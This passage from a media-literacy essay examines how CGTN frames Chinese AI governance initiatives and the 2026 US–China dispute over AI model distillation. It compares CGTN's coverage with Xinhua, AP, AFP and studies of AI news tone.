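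Xu reports that the US State Department had warned of "techno-authoritarian governance", but gives no date or document and suggests such descriptions "may be more reflex than reasoned". Xu also concedes that three tensions remain, including how to spread a state-driven model of innovation without provoking an ideological confrontation. Few of CGTN's other items on the subject acknowledge as much opposition or difficulty.

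The short CGTN video item "Expert: China's GGI key to building inclusive AI governance" quotes only one person. The GGI is the Global Governance Initiative of 2025, which covers international affairs in general, though readers could easily confuse it with the AI initiative of 2023. The person quoted is Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, speaking on a CGTN television programme with the GGI in its title. He and the CGTN commentator Xiao Qian are vice deans of the same institute. The item accurately records what Liang thinks, but it offers no independent evidence that the GGI has improved AI governance anywhere and names no AI rule that the GGI has produced.

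The opening of a report can leave out what prompted a statement, as in CGTN's coverage of the foreign ministry's briefing of 15 September 2026. *China calls for global AI governance framework amid rapid advances* (2026) begins with China calling for a balanced approach and broad international cooperation. Xinhua's fuller account, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), shows that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development and about how China assesses the risks.

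Xinhua reported that Guo called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and pointed to a new set of recommendations, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. He took no position on slowing down, and someone who sees only CGTN's headline and opening sentence would not know that anyone had asked about it. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology* (2026), an Indian report of the same remarks, refers to rising concerns about risk where CGTN's headline refers to "rapid advances". Both headlines are defensible, since Guo spoke of both speed and danger.

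### The arguments over China's proposals

China's case starts from unequal access. Xiao argues that the divide is now about who can shape AI as well as who can use it, and that uses in health, farming and disaster prevention are often more urgent for poorer countries than debates about the most advanced models. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told a training workshop for 37 countries in September 2026 that AI could make "the rich richer and the strong stronger" if a few countries and companies monopolised it. The ministry presents WAICO as a way to make AI technology and services more accessible.

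The *Qiushi* essay cites World Bank figures for this gap, which put a few developed countries' share at 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of venture investment. The inequality is real, but the comparison greatly overstates how much China has in common with countries that have no models at all. China calls itself a developing country, so its own models presumably make up much of the remaining 13 percent.

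China also wants the UN to be the main channel for global rules, arguing that every country has a seat there. But it also works outside the UN, through WAICO, a separate organisation, and through a dialogue it set up with the United States in September 2026. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue marked a change of position, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the dialogue an important path as well, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). A government can pursue both, but he did not explain which would take priority if they conflicted.

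The Strategist rejects most of this case. Its article argues that China promotes openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research. It says China attacks American export restrictions as "overstretching the national security concept" but uses its own control of rare earths in the same way. It also warns that China will export standards that ignore human and political rights.

The charge of self-interest is plausible, and the contrast with rare earths is fair, but training offered out of self-interest can still be useful to the country that receives it. The article cites no provision of WAICO's agreement to support its warning about rights, and quotes nobody from a signatory country. It compares WAICO with the space-weapons treaty that China and Russia proposed in 2008, which attracted few supporters. That comparison is weak because WAICO already has 29 signatories, which the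 article itself calls impressive. ASPI also has a stake in the argument, because the Australian government founded it and Australia's defence department partly funds it.

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Łódź in Poland, is less hostile and has more data. It coded 794 Chinese-language texts by China's diplomats at the UN from 2024 and 2025 and counted how often themes appeared together. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 165 were with development, 121 with governance, 54 with security and only seven with criticism of the West or hegemony. At the UN, then, China talks about AI far more as a matter of development than of rivalry, which fits China's own account of its priorities better than ASPI's.

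Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also conclude that China keeps its principles deliberately vague and leaves out surveillance, data governance and enforcement, which lets it promote global norms without restricting what it does at home. The documents are clearly vague, but it is harder to prove that this is deliberate, and their counts cannot show it. Their coding scheme also had no category for surveillance or data governance, so their finding about omissions rests on their reading of the texts. Elsewhere, however, they write that China increasingly links AI with data protection.

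Their list of missing subjects is still a good guide to reading CGTN on this topic. If an item praises an "inclusive" or "people-centred" framework, readers can check the underlying document for what it says about surveillance, who enforces the framework and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

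## Comparing its framing with that of independent media

A reader can find errors and omissions in a CGTN report by checking it against official documents and test results. Judging its framing also requires a second report of the same event. Framing is the choice of what a report puts first, whom it quotes, what it compares and what it leaves out. Every outlet makes such choices, so CGTN's stand out only in comparison with another outlet's, and the comparison depends heavily on which outlet the reader chooses.

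### Choosing outlets to compare

Two English-language outlets that seem natural choices for comparison are not neutral. The *South China Morning Post* follows Chinese technology closely, but it belongs to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai magazine, has a more critical tone than CGTN, but it is also state-owned and belongs to the same Party-controlled newspaper group as Shine. Its agreement with CGTN is therefore not independent confirmation.

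Both are still worth reading. Alibaba's ownership does not make the *Post*'s reporting wrong, but Alibaba is a party to some of the disputes the paper covers. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post's editorial *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026) accused American officials of "trotting out tired accusations" against Chinese AI. Six weeks later, US security agencies named Alibaba among the companies they were accusing.

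The international news agencies are a better choice. Reuters is part of the Canadian company Thomson Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative of American news organisations, and Agence France-Presse (AFP) has a statute that protects its independence, although the French state provides much of its income. None of them belongs to the Chinese state or to a developer of the Chinese AI models. They do have ties of their own. For example, AP agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI, a rival of the Chinese companies. But they attribute their claims carefully, and they publish quickly enough that it is easy to find a story from the same day as CGTN's. Specialist technology media are useful for details that the agencies leave out.

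Many people read agency stories in a newspaper that has written its own headline. It is safer to compare the opening sentences as well.

### Hope, pride and fear in CGTN's videos

The most systematic evidence on how CGTN frames AI is a study by van Noort, who searched CGTN's YouTube channel for "Artificial Intelligence" on 11 March 2021 and took the first 50 results. The videos dated from 2016 to 2021 and ranged from short clips to long talk shows. Van Noort examined the emotions each video expressed in words and pictures, and how those emotions contributed to China's image.

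In hopeful coverage of the future, presenters described China as "eager to join the race" and catching up with the United States, and they avoided suggesting that one country's gain must be another's loss. Coverage of existing achievements, such as smart airports, speech recognition and hospital systems, expressed pride, often in the words of Chinese chief executives and engineers. One video, titled "China is leading the AI technology in the world", cited an American think tank's figures that 32 percent of Chinese businesses used AI, against 22 percent in the US. The videos variously placed China behind the US, level with it or ahead.

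CGTN's presenters attributed fear to the Americans, as when a talk-show host asked whether the US was "suddenly losing confidence in itself", and used that fear to dismiss the idea of a Chinese threat, especially accusations of stealing intellectual property. The videos also covered fears about AI itself. Guests argued over whether it would destroy jobs, and some predicted losses in accountancy and legal services. Several videos discussed data privacy, though they tended to answer worries about facial recognition by pointing to its use in finding missing people and catching criminals.

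A 2025 review misreads the study as finding that risk was almost absent from the videos. CGTN does discuss the risks of AI, and van Noort reports the fears about jobs and privacy at some length.

The study covers videos, not Sci-Tech's articles, and its sample depended on YouTube's search ranking. It predates ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Van Noort interpreted the videos without counting how often each emotion appeared or comparing them with another broadcaster's, so the results cannot show that CGTN is more hopeful than, for example, the BBC. One pattern from the study recurred in 2026, when Chinese officials and CGTN's commentators explained American accusations of copying as a sign of American anxiety.

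### Is Western coverage unusually negative?

CGTN responds to the charge that its coverage is too positive by arguing that Western coverage is too negative. Its *Innovation or 'theft'?* (2025) argues that some Western media and politicians treated DeepSeek's rise from the start as a story of copying and danger.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides some support for this. It analyses 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 major news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were on other subjects, for comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each article's tone and stated its "moral", the lesson a reader would take from it.

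Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other three regions. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. That gap fell to 5.0 points when they accounted for tone, so about two-thirds of it was associated with the generally more negative tone of North American news. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so it did not depend on any one of them.

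Readers used to American newspapers will therefore find AI coverage from most other places upbeat, but a cheerful tone alone is not a sign of propaganda. CGTN is right to that extent, but it also alleges a bias against China, which the study did not measure. North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8 percent, which suggests that North American journalism is negative in general rather than especially hostile to AI, let alone to Chinese AI.

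The figures also don't show that CGTN is accurate. The sample doesn't include CGTN, and its Chinese articles come from China Daily, which is also state media, and Alibaba's *South China Morning Post*. Tone also doesn't establish accuracy, since a gloomy article about a dangerous product may be correct and a cheerful one may leave out the danger. The two language models agreed only weakly to moderately on which moral keywords were most common, although human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant.

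### The distillation dispute

A study of average tone is little help in judging a particular story. A reader can instead compare two outlets' coverage of the same event, looking at the headline, the first source cited, the evidence, the opposing views and what each outlet left out. The 2026 dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs, is a good case because China and the US disagree about almost everything in it.

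Controversy over distillation had been intensifying in the US AI industry since the beginning of the year, according to an account on Fudan University's website. It also reports that on 23 February Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models with the results. A White House memorandum followed in April. In July, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Trump administration accused the company of copying from Anthropic by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open-weight models in general at the same time. Three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the September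 accusation in a joint advisory published on the 8th.

Hardly anyone disputes that distillation is a legitimate technique. The accusation is that Chinese companies got the outputs they used for it by breaking the rules of the services that produced them. Coverage that discusses only whether the technique is legitimate can be accurate without addressing that accusation.

CGTN's news item on the April memorandum, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026), begins with the foreign ministry's opposition to American "smears and defamation". It then explains that the spokesperson was answering a question about a US accusation "regarding intellectual property of AI laboratories", still without mentioning distillation. The wording is almost identical to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), which a China Daily website had published three hours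 earlier. CGTN was therefore relaying a story whose framing came from the ministry and the state news agency.

Three days later CGTN published a commentary that did explain the technique, Xu's (2026) *The fallout of US turning a technical term into a geopolitical weapon*. It describes how a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and argues that if learning from outputs is theft, "much of modern science collapses into illegitimacy". Xu grants that concerns about intellectual property should not be dismissed, but the commentary names no accused company and omits the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had alleged two months before. The comparison with science fails because building on a published paper does not involve opening false accounts to read it. Fudan's account includes the allegation, so a Chinese institution could evidently publish it.

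The September exchange allows a closer comparison. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) is an AP story from 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's reply from the same day. CGTN's *Is AI facing a 'distillation' problem?* (2026) followed on 10 September. For CGTN, the table covers the headline and the summary shown with it in search results and on social media.

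| | AP, on ABC News | Xinhua | CGTN, headline and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | China "hits back" at US claims | China "firmly opposes" "groundless allegations" | A question, with "distillation" in quotation marks |
| First source | China's reply, then the US agencies | Chinese commerce ministry | Two AI scholars |
| Evidence given | The agencies' claims about indirect access and shared subscriptions | The ministry's claim that US firms distil too | The scholars' definition of distillation |
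| Opposing voice | China's foreign ministry | None | None; the scholars "offer a similar take" |
| Left out | Outside researchers; two of the six companies | The agencies, the companies and the alleged breach of terms | The agencies, the companies and the alleged breach of terms |

The last column is based on a summary, so it indicates what CGTN emphasised but not what its full article omits. The summary focuses on what distillation is, whereas AP focused on the alleged conduct. AP reported the agencies' claims that Chinese companies sent requests through "multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access", broke the American companies' terms of use and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It also quoted the Chinese foreign ministry at some length and asked four of the accused companies for comment, but none replied immediately.

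AP's story has gaps too. It quotes no outside researcher and does not explain that distillation is a common practice, which is central to China's defence. This may be partly because AP last updated the story about six hours before Xinhua published the commerce ministry's fuller reply. AP named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Caixin Global (2026) added MiniMax and StepFun and reported the alleged scale, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". Stan (2026) also counted six companies in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, an article on the technology site The Next Web.

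The headlines also differ in attribution. AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) puts "groundless" in quotation marks and makes clear that the word is China's. Xinhua wrote "groundless allegations" without quotation marks and named the ministry only at the end of the headline, so a hurried reader could take the ministry's judgement for an established fact.

### Doubts about the accusation, and about the replies

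The American claims need the same scrutiny as the Chinese ones. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim about K3 and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Shen writes for the *South China Morning Post*, so Alibaba's interest matters here, but readers can look up the researchers and judge their arguments directly.

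According to AP, the September advisory was more detailed than the earlier accusations, but it was still the accusers' own account, and AP offered no independent confirmation. A writer could describe this fairly in one sentence by attributing the accusation to the US agencies, specifying the alleged conduct, and reporting that China rejects the accusation.

China's replies also have weaknesses. Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026) reports that in July the commerce ministry accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation note from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both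 countries. Both statements could be true, but how common the practice is hardly matters if the companies did not do it.

China's Ministry of Commerce also accused American companies of distillation. In an English statement, it said "it is understood" that many of them have distilled Chinese models, a phrase that gives no source. By September, according to Xinhua, the ministry was claiming that some American firms had disclosed this themselves. Such disclosures would be better evidence, and easy to check if the ministry had named the firms, but Xinhua's report does not include any names. The claim also concerns open-weight models. Distilling one of these is not obviously comparable to using false accounts on a closed service, although the model's licence would matter.

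Between them, Reuters and AFP reported China's main arguments in July. Reuters itself described distillation as a widely used technique, and AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) put the counter-accusation in the headline. Xinhua's September coverage reported that the US had accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, but not which companies or how they were supposed to have done it.

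CGTN has sometimes included more of the other side. Its November 2025 article quotes OpenAI's accusation that companies in China and elsewhere were trying to distil American models, and reports the view of David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, that DeepSeek was innovative but some months behind. It then argues, correctly, that distillation does not copy source code or reproduce a model's internal design, but it does not address whether anyone broke a service's terms to get the outputs.

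### Evan Osnos's praise

CGTN can also frame a subject by choosing which foreign coverage to relay. *Evan Osnos: China's AI gains over a decade exceed expectations* (CGTN, 4 September 2026) relays remarks that Osnos, a *New Yorker* writer, made to CNN. According to CGTN, he said that China's progress in AI had exceeded expectations, partly because of attention from the leadership and a decade of sustained commitment.

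Osnos is a credible observer. He lived in Beijing from 2005 to 2013, won a National Book Award for a book on China, and had just returned there to report an essay, "The Future, Made in China". CGTN credits CNN and keeps the word "partly", so there is no reason to think it invented or inflated his remarks, but it may have left out others.

A search found no transcript of the CNN interview. The nearest match is a 17-minute conversation with Walter Isaacson, Amanpour and Company's *Will the Future Be Made in China?* (2026), which the American public broadcaster PBS posted on 11 August. PBS makes the programme in collaboration with CNN, but this conversation has not been confirmed as the interview CGTN used. PBS introduces it as a discussion of how China "has pushed itself forward — and held itself back". CGTN's headline and summary cover only how China has pushed itself forward. If the CNN interview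 was similar, CGTN selected the praise and left out the criticism, but this is a guess until the recordings are compared.

Osnos gave other long interviews about the essay that summer, including one on the American radio programme Fresh Air (2026). Another, Sinica's *The Future, Made in China*, has a transcript, in which the host calls the essay "far more than another breathless account" of Chinese technology. These interviews are better sources for Osnos's overall view than CGTN's summary. A writer who wants only the quoted judgement would do better to find and cite the CNN recording, as the opinion of a journalist who knows China well. Osnos did not test any models, and neither he nor CGTN's summary specifies whose expectations China exceeded.
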